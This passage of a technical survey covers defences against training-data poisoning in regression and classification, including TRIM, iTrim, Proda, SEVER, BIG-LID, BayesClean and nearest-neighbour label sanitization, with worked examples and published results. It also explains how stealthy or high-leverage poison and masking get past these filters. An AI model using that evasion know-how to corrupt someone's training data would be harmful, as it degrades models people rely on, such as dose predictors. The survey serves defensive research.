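| (5,5) | −0.20 | (5,5) | y = 2.8 − 0.2x | 1.60 |

Only the starting subset that leaves out the poisoned point leads to the correct line. The other five lead to fits that keep the poisoned point and discard a clean one.

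When TRIM starts without (2,2), the first line has a slope of −0.19. The point (5,5) has the largest residual, 2.48, compared with 1.55 for the poisoned point. TRIM drops (5,5), takes (2,2) back and refits. The mean squared error on the kept points falls from 3.10 to 1.60, so the fit has improved by TRIM's own measure. On the new line, the poisoned point has a residual of only 0.8, while (5,5) has one of 3.2. The next round keeps the same five points, so TRIM stops.

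This is a local minimum, because changing only the line or only the subset does not lower the loss, although changing both together would bring it to zero. TORRENT, which starts by fitting all the points, gets stuck on the same line, as the capped-loss search did earlier.

The failure here comes from the poisoned point's leverage. If the attacker instead puts the point at (3,−7), which is also 10 below the clean line but in the middle of the $x$ values, TRIM reaches y = x from all six starts. A point in the middle can pull the line down but can't tilt it towards itself, so it has the largest residual after the first fit and TRIM drops it. TRIM can therefore recover from a start that contains poison, provided the poison still fits worse than the clean samples do.

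Restarts fix the original example, because the correct line has the lowest loss of the three possible endings. Each random start has a one in six chance of finding it, so a defender needs 26 starts to bring the risk of missing it below 1%.

Smaller starting subsets work better. FAST-LTS, the algorithm that RobPy implements, starts with just enough samples to determine a model (two for a straight line), then adds the samples closest to that model until it has $h$. As with RANSAC, ten of the 15 pairs are clean and all lead to y = x, so five starts bring the risk of missing that line below 1%.

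This advantage shrinks as the model grows, for the same reason that RANSAC needs so many draws for a large model. A penalised model can start from fewer samples than it has coefficients, and *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (2026) describes many small starts as the way to compute the LASSO version of least trimmed squares. TRIM as published starts only once, from a random subset of size $n$. On a large dataset that subset will almost certainly contain poison, so TRIM depends on later rounds to remove it.

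Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, use randomness within the procedure to escape bad stopping points. Their guarantee holds even when nearly all the observed values are corrupt, but only if the adversary chooses the corruptions without seeing the data, and someone who poisons a dataset on purpose may well have seen it.

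### What the theorems guarantee

Jagielski and colleagues prove two theorems about TRIM. The first is that it always stops. Neither choosing the samples with the smallest residuals nor refitting can raise the loss, and there are only finitely many subsets of size $n$, so the loss can't keep falling forever. The theorem gives no useful limit on the number of rounds, but TRIM needed a few dozen at most in the experiments.

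The second theorem concerns accuracy. Let $\theta^\star$ be the parameters fitted to the clean data $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ alone, and let $\hat\theta$ be the global optimum of TRIM's joint problem, meaning the best combination of parameters and subset that exists. If the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, $\alpha=p/n$, is below 1, there is a set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean samples for which

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\Bigl(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Bigr)\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{tr}},\theta^\star)$$

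The proof is short:

1. The clean data is itself a subset of size $n$, so it is one of the candidates. The best candidate can't have a higher loss than $\mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{tr}},\theta^\star)$.
2. The best subset contains at most $\alpha n$ poisoned samples, because no more exist. At least $(1-\alpha)n$ of its samples are therefore clean, and that many of them form $D'$.
3. The squared errors on $D'$ add up to no more than those on the whole subset. Averaging over $(1-\alpha)n$ samples instead of $n$ raises the bound by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which equals $1+\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

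The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the attacker made the poisoned samples or how the clean data is distributed, which is unusual for guarantees of this kind.

The factor is easy to misread because $\alpha$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, not the poison rate. Jagielski and colleagues use the example of $\alpha=20\%$, which gives a factor of 1.25 but is a poison rate of 16.7%. At a poison rate of 20%, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. At a poison rate of 4%, the factor is 1.04. The factor grows without limit as the poison rate approaches 50%. Bhatia and colleagues explain that no method could do much better at that point, because an attacker who controls half the data can make that half fit a second model as well as the clean half fits the first.

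The theorem does not cover what TRIM returns, because step 1 of the proof holds for the global optimum, but TRIM may stop at a local minimum with a higher loss than the clean fit. In the six-point example, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the factor is 1.25. The clean points lie exactly on a line, so the right-hand side is zero and the global optimum must fit four clean points perfectly. From four of its six starts, TRIM instead reaches a line with a mean squared error of 1.84 on the four clean points it keeps. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM may miss the global minimum, and rely on experiments to show how close it comes.

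Even for the global optimum, the theorem's bound doesn't cover $\alpha n$ of the clean samples. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this matters little when $\alpha$ is small, because the clean samples all come from the same distribution, but trimming doesn't leave samples out at random. Suppose a model predicts one number for everybody, and the 100 clean values are 80 zeros and 20 tens. Fitted to the clean data, the model predicts 2. If an attacker adds 20 more zeros, the best subset of 100 is all zeros, and the model predicts 0. It satisfies the bound because it has no error on the 80 clean zeros, but the 20 people with a value of 10 no longer affect it.

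Bhatia and colleagues prove a guarantee closer to what a defender would want, because it covers the answer that the loop returns. TORRENT recovers the true coefficients exactly if the attacker corrupts only the observed values and the clean values contain no noise. The features must also meet a condition that in effect prevents any small group of samples from having too much leverage. Gaussian features meet this condition when there are enough samples and less than 1/65 of them, or about 1.5%, are corrupted. The six-point example does not meet it, because the quantity that must be below 1 is at least 12.

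In experiments, the loop tolerated far more corruption than the proof allows. One version of TORRENT handled 40% corrupted values in a problem with 50,000 features. The theorems may be pessimistic, but an average over simulated problems is weak evidence about the worst case an attacker could construct.

### The 2018 experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three public datasets. The first contains 5,700 patients, and the task is to predict their Warfarin dose. The second comes from the platform Lending Club, and the task is to predict a loan's interest rate. The third covers the sale prices of 1,460 houses. After the researchers converted categories into numbers, the datasets had 167, 89 and 275 features respectively. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, trained on a third of them, and averaged the results over five runs.

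The published comparisons cover LASSO and ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. For each dataset and model, they used the strongest attack found by optimisation, with poison rates from 4% to 20% in steps of 4 percentage points.

The attacks greatly increased the error of undefended models, multiplying the mean squared error by 155.7 in the worst case. For the Warfarin data, Jagielski and colleagues also expressed the errors as changes in dose. The median weekly dose predicted before the attack was 30 mg. The table shows how much the predicted doses changed at a poison rate of 20%.

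| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least, ridge | Dose changed by at least, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.54% | 37.20% |
| 75% | 87.50% | 93.49% |
| 50% | 150.99% | 139.31% |
| 25% | 274.18% | 224.08% |
| 10% | 459.63% | 358.89% |

The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, including the 93.49% for three quarters of patients, but its table lists them as quantiles, so each is the minimum change for that share of patients. Poisoning also did serious harm at a lower rate of 8%, changing the dose by 75.06% for half the patients.

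With TRIM, the error was at most 1% higher than that of a model trained on clean data, for both kinds of regression on all three datasets. For LASSO on the house price data, it was 6.42% lower, perhaps because TRIM also removed some unusual but genuine sales.

The other defences did much worse than TRIM. On the house price dataset, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60.22, and Huber's method multiplied that error by another 3.28. Rejection on negative impact, which drops samples that seem to harm a model's accuracy, gave an error 18.11% higher than that of the undefended model. RANSAC helped, but the error was still 4.66 times the clean level. TRIM was also the fastest, taking 0.02 seconds on average on this dataset, against 0.33 for RANSAC and 7.86 for Huber's method.

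Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failures to the similarity between their poisoned samples and the clean ones, which means methods designed for outliers don't detect them. The features are similar, but the most damaging attacks also push the observed value far from the correct line, often to the end of its permitted range. Once the fit is roughly right, these samples have large residuals, so TRIM removes them. The attacks were also optimised against a model trained with no filter, so an adaptive attack would have been a harder test of TRIM.

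The choice of baselines also favors TRIM, since RANSAC works poorly with hundreds of coefficients and Huber's loss works poorly with high-leverage points. The comparison left out TORRENT and the LASSO version of least trimmed squares, the two methods most like TRIM. The results are good evidence that trimming works better than capping the loss against these attacks, but they don't show that TRIM works better than earlier forms of trimming.

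TRIM also takes as an input the number of poisoned samples, which a real defender would not know. Jagielski and colleagues tested only availability attacks and left attacks on particular predictions to future work. Low average error would be weak evidence that a model is safe from those.

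## Regression filters when the amount of poison is unknown or the attack is subtle

TRIM discards as many samples as the defender specifies, but in practice the defender has to guess how many are poisoned and can't be sure that any are. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured the effect of a wrong guess. They poisoned the Warfarin, loan and house price datasets at a rate of 4%, ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0 to 10% in steps of two percentage points, and trained a model on the remaining data each time. The error on separate test data was lowest when the assumed rate was 4%. At lower assumed rates, some poisoned samples remained and distorted the fit. At higher ones, TRIM removed clean samples as well as the poisoned ones, so the training data no longer resembled the data the model would be used on.

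### Searching for the poison rate

The usual way to choose a setting like this is to hold back part of the data, try several values, and keep the one that predicts the held-back part best. That doesn't work here because the held-back part would contain poison too. Müller and colleagues proposed a method called iTrim, which looks at the training loss instead:

1. Choose the highest plausible poison rate, and space candidate rates evenly from zero up to it.
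2. Run TRIM with each candidate, and record the model's loss on the samples TRIM keeps.
3. Go up through the candidates, and stop at the first one whose loss differs from the previous candidate's by less than a threshold $t$.
4. Run TRIM with that rate.

The loss tends to fall as TRIM discards more samples, but unevenly. On the Warfarin data with 4% poison, it dropped by several orders of magnitude as the assumed poisoning rate rose from 0 to 4%, then barely changed. The loss levels off once TRIM has removed the last badly fitting poisoned samples. With features and observed values scaled between 0 and 1, thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well, and the researchers chose 0.001.

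The published rule slightly overestimates the poisoning rate. In the Warfarin example, the loss first changes by a small amount between 4% and 6%, so the rule picks 6%. On clean data, the rule can't pick anything lower than the first candidate above zero, so iTrim always discards some good samples. Spacing the candidates more closely reduces this waste but requires more runs of TRIM.

The main evaluation covered 26 datasets, seven kinds of model and poison rates from 0 to 10%. TRIM was set to assume a rate of 14% throughout, while iTrim searched for the rate between 0 and 14%. Müller and colleagues found that iTrim gave a lower test error in almost all cases. Its advantage was clearest at poison rates below 8% and shrank as the true rate approached 14%. The comparison put TRIM at a disadvantage because its assumed rate was too high in every test, though a cautious defender might well choose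 a high rate. An iTrim run took 1.6 minutes on average.

The search depends on the poison fitting much worse than the clean data. It did in these tests because the attack moved observed values to the far end of their permitted range. If the poison fitted nearly as well as the clean samples, the loss would fall gradually and there would be no bend to find.

### Why Huber's loss worked on the Warfarin data

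The Warfarin records came from 59 contributors, so the average contributor supplied 1.7% of them. Müller and colleagues added 2% poison, roughly what one dishonest contributor could supply, and measured the mean absolute error of the predicted doses.

| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | 2% poison, filtered with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
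| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Median of all seven models | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |

For the median model, the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by 21%. iTrim undid nearly all the damage. Huber regression hardly needed a filter, since its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46 without one.

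In the 2018 tests, by contrast, Huber's method more than tripled the error on poisoned house price data. The most likely reason is that the attacks were different. The 2020 attack kept the features of real samples and changed only their observed values. Its poisoned samples therefore had ordinary leverage and very large residuals, whose influence Huber's loss limits. The optimised attacks of 2018 also chose the features, so they could give poisoned samples high leverage, which Huber's loss does not limit. The poison rates also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

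In the six-point example, the accuracy of Huber's loss depends on the position of the poisoned point. With that point at (10,0), Huber's loss gives a slope of −0.24 instead of 1. With the point at (3,−7), in the middle of the $x$ values, least squares gives y = x − 1.67. Huber's loss with the same threshold as before gives y = x − 0.2, which is nearly right.

The effect of an attack also depends on the model. One of the 2018 attacks places its samples at the extremes of the feature range. It does serious damage to linear models, but when Müller and colleagues added 10% of this poison to a neural network's training data, the mean squared error only rose from 0.051 to 0.055. Unlike a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere, a flexible model can fit the poisoned samples in their corner and the clean samples elsewhere. The network may still have fit the poison, because few test inputs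 fall in that corner and wrong predictions there would barely affect the average error.

### Proda and the price of many small starts

TRIM's single random start is another weakness. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, proposed a filter called Proda that starts from many small groups instead:

1. Draw β groups of γ samples at random, and fit a model to each group.
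2. For each model, find the $n$ samples closest to it, where $n$ is the assumed number of clean samples.
3. Refit each model to its $n$ samples, and keep the set with the lowest mean squared error.

RANSAC's formula gives the number of groups to draw so that the chance of every group containing poison is 0.001%. This number rises steeply with group size. A group needs at least one more sample than there are features, and Wen and colleagues found that results became stable only when the group size γ was close to the square of the number of features. At a poison rate of 20%, groups of 6 require 38 draws, groups of 50 require about 807,000, and groups of 60 require 7.5 million. Because of the computing time, the researchers tested the filter on only three to eight features per dataset. The full house price data has 275 features, so even the smallest permitted group would require about $6\times10^{27}$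 draws.

Wen and colleagues estimate that in typical cases TRIM takes 0.021 seconds, while Proda takes 807 seconds with groups of 50. They still present Proda as the faster method, because TRIM could in theory work through an enormous number of subsets before it stops. TRIM never came near that worst case in the 2018 experiments.

They advise a defender who doesn't know the poison rate to assume 20%, reasoning that few attackers could control more. The table gives the mean squared error with LASSO and groups of 70.

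| Dataset | Clean data | True rate 20%, assumed 10% | True rate 20%, assumed 20% | True rate 4%, assumed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.069 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Guessing too low leaves harmful poison in the data. Wen and colleagues measured error on the dataset that each filter returned, and that error naturally falls when a filter discards the samples that fit worst. This may explain why guessing too high looks harmless in the last column, contrary to the 2020 finding about TRIM. On a fourth dataset, of bicycle rentals, the error after filtering was about $10^{-19}$, which means the model fit the kept samples perfectly but doesn't show how well it would predict new ones. Müller and colleagues measured error on separate test data, so their result is a better guide to the effect of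 guessing too high.

### Trimming in fewer dimensions

Proda requires too much computation when there are many features, because each extra feature means more samples per group. Three years earlier, in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, Liu, Li and colleagues had suggested reducing the number of features before trimming. Features are often correlated, as a house's floor area, number of rooms and number of bathrooms tend to be, so a few underlying quantities may account for nearly all the variation. The clean feature matrix is then close to a matrix of low rank $k$. The method finds the $k$-dimensional subspace that the clean samples occupy, describes every sample by its $k$ coordinates there, and runs trimmed regression on those coordinates.

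An attacker can interfere with either step, by adding samples that tilt the subspace or samples that lie inside it but have wrong observed values. The method therefore also trims when finding the subspace, by looking for the $n$ samples whose features a rank-$k$ matrix fits best.

Liu and colleagues work out exactly when the right subspace can be recovered if the features contain no noise. Let $n$ be the number of clean samples, $p$ the number of poisoned samples, and $m$ the largest number of clean samples that fit into a subspace with one dimension fewer, $k-1$. If $p+m<n$, an exhaustive search recovers the right subspace whatever the attacker does. If $p+m\ge n$, there is an attack against which no method succeeds more than half the time. The limit therefore depends on rare kinds of clean data. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 clean loan records, and one of its underlying quantities varies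 in only 50 of them. The other 950 fit into the smaller subspace, so 50 poisoned samples are enough to prevent reliable recovery.

Once the method has the right subspace, a second theorem bounds the average squared gap between its predictions and those of the true model:

$$4\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)^{2}\times(\text{a logarithmic factor})$$

Here σ is the size of the noise in the observed values, α is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, and the logarithmic factor depends on how much certainty the defender wants. At a poison rate of 20%, the bound is only 16% higher than with no poison. Unlike TRIM's theorem, this guarantee covers predictions on new clean data. But the bound is loose, since even without poison it allows an average squared gap of 16σ² before the logarithmic factor.

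The results assume that the observed value is a linear function of the underlying quantities plus random noise, and that the defender knows a lower bound on the number of clean samples and an upper bound on the rank. These assumptions are milder than those of some earlier work, which needed every feature to be independent of the others. Requiring low rank is still restrictive, because when a category such as neighbourhood is turned into yes-or-no features, nearly every neighbourhood adds a dimension. The theorems also describe exhaustive searches that take exponential time, so the practical version of the method has to approximate them.

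### SEVER's score combines residual and leverage

SEVER, which Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, ranks samples by their gradients instead of the residuals used by the filters described so far. A sample's gradient is the direction and strength with which it pulls on the model's parameters. To move the fit, a group of poisoned samples has to pull in roughly the same direction, which should make the gradients vary unusually widely in that direction. SEVER fits the model, finds the direction $v$ along which the gradients vary most (the top singular direction), removes the samples whose gradients project most strongly onto it, and repeats. The spectral-signatures filter applies a similar score to a neural network's representations.

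For squared loss, the gradient has a simple form. If $x_i$ includes a 1 for the constant and $e_i$ is the residual, as before, then

$$g_i=\nabla_\theta\,(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i)^2=-2\,e_i\,x_i$$

The gradient is the residual multiplied by the features. SEVER subtracts the average gradient before scoring, but at a least-squares fit that average is zero, so the score is

$$\tau_i=(g_i^\top v)^2=4\,e_i^2\,(x_i^\top v)^2$$

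A sample scores high if it has a large residual, if its features extend far along $v$, or if both are moderately large. The score is similar to Cook's distance, where leverage corresponds to the extent along $v$.

On the original six points, the poisoned point at (10,0) has the highest SEVER score, even though two clean points have larger residuals. Without the constant factor of 4, the scores are 271 for the poisoned point, 179 for the clean point at (5,5), and at most 37 for the others. Removing the poisoned point and refitting gives the correct line. The margin is much narrower than with Cook's distance, where the values were 10.2 and 0.23, because Cook's formula, unlike SEVER's, corrects for how far a high-leverage point has pulled the fit towards itself.

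Masking can still defeat SEVER. With two poisoned points at (10,0), each scores 80 and the clean point (5,5) scores 212, so SEVER removes (5,5) first. If it continues, it removes (4,4) next. This is a severe test because the dataset is tiny and two of its seven points (29%) are poisoned. SEVER has proofs of robustness, but they depend on assumptions about the data.

### Measuring how isolated a sample is

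A fit that has moved towards the poison can't distort the distances between samples. Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, in *Closing the BIG-LID*, use those distances in a 2021 filter based on local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which measures how quickly a sample gains neighbours as the search moves outwards. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the distances from a sample to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest of them, the estimate is

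$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

A sample with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of 1.7. A sample far from the rest of the data, with neighbours at 10, 11, 12 and 13, has an LID of 7.9, because its neighbours are all almost equally far away.

High LID alone doesn't identify the poison. When only 10% of the samples are poisoned, the unusual clean samples swamp them. BIG-LID therefore narrows the field first:

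1. Calculate how strongly the error on a validation set responds to a small change in each training sample, and select the samples with the strongest effect. Poisoned samples make up a much larger share of this selection.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the selected samples' LID values, and mark as suspect the samples that probably belong to the higher curve.
3. Give the suspects a low weight, retrain, and repeat with the remaining samples.
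4. After all the rounds, keep the model with the lowest validation error.

By the eightieth round, the list of suspects contained more than half of the poisoned samples on each of three datasets, along with a smaller share of the clean ones. Deleting the suspects increased the model's error, so Weerasinghe and colleagues gave them less weight instead. With any filter, losing clean samples can do more harm on complex data than removing poisoned ones does good.

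The researchers tested nonlinear regression against an attack that could change features only within a limit. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack raised the mean squared error of undefended models by 7.4% on data about household appliances, 24.4% on house prices and 28.8% on heart disease. With BIG-LID, the increase stayed below 5% on the appliance and house data at poison rates up to 6%. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber's method did worse than no defence in most cases. Weerasinghe and colleagues think TRIM failed because it removed clean samples. The poor performance of Huber's method also fits the explanation of the Warfarin result, since this attack changed the features.

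They then gave the attacker an extra goal, to keep the LID of the poison low. This adaptive attack raised the error by less than 1% on every dataset at a poison rate of 10%. The result is weaker evidence for the filter than it looks, because the attack followed gradients that assume each sample's neighbours stay the same. The neighbours change as the samples move, so the gradients were misleading, and a better-designed attack might do more harm. The original attack already did more harm, and an attacker who knows the filter could still choose it.

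BIG-LID doesn't require the poison rate, but it needs a validation set to select influential samples and to choose the final model. If the defender splits the validation set off from the suspect data, the set will contain poison. Müller and colleagues rejected cross-validation for the same reason.

### Stealthy attacks and the 2026 evaluation

Most tests of regression filters use attacks that do as much damage as possible. A real attacker may accept less damage to lower the risk of discovery. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested defences against attacks ranging from those designed only for damage to those designed mostly for stealth. The attacker knew the data and the model but not which defence was in use.

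The study tested poison rates from 0 to 45% on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliances. The researchers consider the high rates plausible for data from sensors. Many sensors come from the same few suppliers and share the same flaws, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise more with little extra effort.

Each result is the percentage by which a defence lowers the test error compared with no defence. A negative figure means the defence made the model worse. The table gives the results for linear regression.

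| Defence | What it relies on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's method | Poison has large residuals | Poor on every dataset except appliances |
| TRIM | Poison has larger residuals than clean data | Usually good at low poison rates, worse at high ones |
| SEVER | Poison has large gradients in a shared direction | Much the same as TRIM |
| Proda | Some small group is clean, and its fit exposes the poison | Much the same as TRIM |
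| DUTI | A trusted set reveals which samples mislead the model | Good, except on Boston house prices |
| BayesClean | Poison lies outside the model's range of uncertainty | More stable, and better than most above 20–30% poison |

Some defences helped only at poison rates below about 15%, even against attacks designed only to do damage. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences made the error higher than with no defence. Those attacks also did the least damage to an undefended model, so a defence had less to repair and was more likely to do net harm.

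TRIM assumes that poisoned samples fit worse than clean ones, and here that assumption failed. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data and a version of TRIM that was given the exact number of poisoned samples. It began to miss poisoned samples once the poisoning rate reached about 24%. They believe the fit had by then moved so far towards the poison that the clean samples had residuals as large or larger, which is masking again on a larger scale. In another simulated case, TRIM discarded several clean samples and no poisoned ones, and its line was further from the truth than the line fitted to all the data.

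Some of the settings exaggerate how badly the defences do. The researchers set every defence that needs a preset number of samples to reject to discard 40% throughout. In a dataset of 1,000 samples with 5% poison, at least 350 of the 400 rejected samples would be clean, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected. Müller and colleagues had already measured this effect of overestimating the poison rate, and the study did not include iTrim, which tries to avoid it. The researchers also ran Proda with groups of only five samples to save time. The loan data has 88 features, for which Proda's designers would require groups of at least 89, and at a poison rate of 20% that means nearly five billion draws. The test therefore shows that Proda fails on such data when the groups are small enough to be practical, but not whether it would fail with groups of the size its designers require.

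DUTI's weak result may be due to the size of its trusted set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave it 296 trusted samples for the appliance data but only eight for the Boston house price data, which has 13 features. Eight samples can't determine 13 coefficients, so they may not have been enough to show which training samples were misleading.

BayesClean is the study's own proposal. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance as well as a value:

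$$\sigma_*^2=\hat\beta^{-1}+x_*^\top\,\Sigma\,x_*$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the data, and the second is the uncertainty about the coefficients, which is larger for inputs unlike the training data. BayesClean rejects samples that lie too many standard deviations from their predictions, so the defender doesn't specify how many to reject. When poison is inconsistent with the clean data, the noise estimate rises and the filter accepts a wider range of values, so it doesn't have to reject a fixed share of the clean samples even when the fit is heavily poisoned.

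The experiments used a narrow band, rejecting every sample more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. If the noise is normally distributed, this keeps only about 38% of a clean dataset. That can be enough to fit a linear model with a few dozen features when the dataset has thousands of samples, but might not be for a smaller or more varied dataset. The researchers also did not test BayesClean against an attack designed to defeat it.

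The defences generally did worse on neural networks, which the study tested on the loan and heart disease data. Negative results were common across the defences, but BayesClean remained competitive in most cases, even though it uses a linear model to assess the samples.

All these experiments measured average error, so they don't show how well the filters work against attacks that target chosen inputs. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that a targeted attack on linear regression also changes other predictions. This happens because every prediction uses the same coefficients. Neural networks don't constrain the attacker in this way.

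## Filters that measure distance and loss in classification data

A classifier predicts a category instead of a number, so there is no residual to inspect. The defender can still measure how far a sample lies from others with the same label, or how badly a trained classifier fits it. The simplest filters work directly on the features, such as pixel values or word counts.

### Five ways to score a sample

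*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five scores that cover a broad range of approaches. The scores are easiest to write for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The class centres $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average features of the samples with each label.

| Filter | Score of a sample with features $x$ and label $y$ |
|---|---|
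| Sphere | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ |
| Loss | $\max(0,\;1-y\,\theta^\top x)$ |
| Reconstruction | $\lVert x-VV^\top x\rVert$ |
| Neighbour | Distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour |

The sphere filter measures a sample's distance to the centre of its class and treats all directions alike. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, on the assumption that this is the direction that matters for telling the classes apart. The loss filter trains a classifier on all the data and removes the samples it fits worst, much like running TRIM for only one round. The formula in the table is the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. It is zero for a sample well on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 for a misclassified sample.

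The reconstruction filter uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the data. These directions are the columns of $V$, and a sample's score measures the part of the sample that they don't capture. Like Liu and colleagues' method for regression, the filter assumes that clean data lies close to a low-dimensional subspace.

A small example shows how the scores differ. Four clean samples labelled −1 lie around (0,0), at (−1,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Four clean samples labelled +1 lie in the same pattern around (4,0). The boundary with the widest margin is the vertical line x = 2. The defender fits each filter to these eight samples, and the table gives the resulting scores for two further samples, both labelled +1.

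| Filter | Highest clean score | Sample at (0,0) | Sample at (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Slab | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Loss | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reconstruction, one direction | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Neighbour, $k=2$ | 1.41 | 1 | 4.12 |

The sample at (0,0) has ordinary features and the wrong label. The reconstruction and neighbour scores don't use the label, so they miss it. The sample at (4,4) has unusual features but lies on the correct side of the boundary, and the slab and loss filters miss it. Only the sphere filter catches both samples, though this advantage fades when there are thousands of features.

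Koh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 5% of samples in each class. This rule needs no estimate of the poison rate, but it discards 5% of the data even when there is no attack.

### Fitting the filter on a trusted set

If the defender computes centres and distances from the suspect data, poison can distort them. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, avoid this by fitting the filter on trusted samples:

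1. Split the trusted set by label.
2. Within each class, score every trusted sample, for example by the distance to its fifth nearest neighbour.
3. Set a threshold $t_y$ for each class at a high percentile of those scores, such as the 99th.
4. Score each new sample against the trusted samples that share its label, and remove it if the score exceeds $t_y$.

Comparing a sample only with its own class makes the neighbour score sensitive to labels. In the small example, the mislabelled sample at (0,0) would score 4.12 instead of 1. The percentile sets the false alarm rate at roughly 1% if new clean data resembles the trusted data.

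The researchers tested this filter against attacks that optimise the poison to do as much damage as possible to a linear classifier, without trying to conceal it. On Spambase, a set of emails described by 54 word features, adding 40 poisoned emails to 200 clean ones raised the test error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the filter, the error was 11.4%, the same as when the filter was used on unpoisoned data, so it had probably removed every poisoned email. The second task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST. Adding 160 poisoned images to 800 clean ones raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter reduced it to 7.0%, still nearly twice the clean error.

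A score that takes less computation, the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted samples, did about as well. A more elaborate score, which compares the density of the data around a sample with the density around its neighbours, gave the lowest error on the emails and the highest on the digits. Paudice and colleagues suspect that it did poorly on the digits because density is hard to estimate with 784 features.

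These experiments used as many trusted samples as untrusted ones. A defender with that much trusted data could train on it alone, but the published comparison doesn't include that option. The results show that the poison was easy to recognise, but not how few trusted samples are enough to detect it.

Label flipping, in which the attacker changes only labels, did less damage but was harder to detect. When the attacker flipped labels at random on Spambase at the 20% setting, the filter reduced the error from 18.0% to 14.9%, undoing less than half of the damage. The flipped emails were real, and many lay close to emails that correctly had the same label.

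### Relabelling by neighbours' votes

A flipped label leaves the features intact, so a defender may be able to correct the label and keep the sample. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, do this by a vote. For each sample, find its $k$ nearest neighbours and the most common label among them. Then

$$y_i\leftarrow \hat y_i \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{\text{neighbours with label }\hat y_i}{k}\;\ge\;\eta$$

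where $\hat y_i$ is that most common label and $\eta$ is a threshold between 0.5 and 1. The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes. In the small example, the four nearest neighbours of the mislabelled sample at (0,0) all have the label −1, so the vote corrects it.

The main experiments set $\eta$ to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label among a sample's neighbours always has at least half the votes, so every sample is given that label regardless of its original one. Higher thresholds relabelled fewer samples and gave less protection.

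The attack in these tests flipped the labels that did most harm to a linear classifier. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast cancer records, by 6.0 on the digits 1 and 7, and by 4.5 on Spambase. After relabelling, the error was close to its clean level on the breast cancer records and Spambase, and very slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels. Paudice and colleagues expect these mistakes to occur mainly where the classes overlap and to affect both classes about equally, so the boundary shouldn't shift much.

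The method suits this attack because the most damaging labels to flip belong to samples deep inside their own class, where neighbours share a label. It is less effective against an attacker who flips labels near the boundary. It would also fail if flipped samples lay close together and outvoted the clean ones, a case the researchers leave to future work. They chose $k$ with a trusted set of 100 samples, again as large as the training set.

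### A certified bound on the damage

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a worse one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) instead compute an upper bound on the damage any attack could do against a given filter. They study a defender who removes every sample outside a permitted region $F$ and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. Here $F$ is the set of samples that pass both the sphere and slab filters.

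Let $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ be the $n$ clean samples, $\alpha$ the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, and $\ell$ the loss. The bound on the classifier's average loss on new data is

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i\in D_{\mathrm{tr}}}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\;+\;\alpha\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

The argument has four steps:

1. With enough data and a suitable penalty on large weights, the loss on new samples is close to the loss on the clean training samples.
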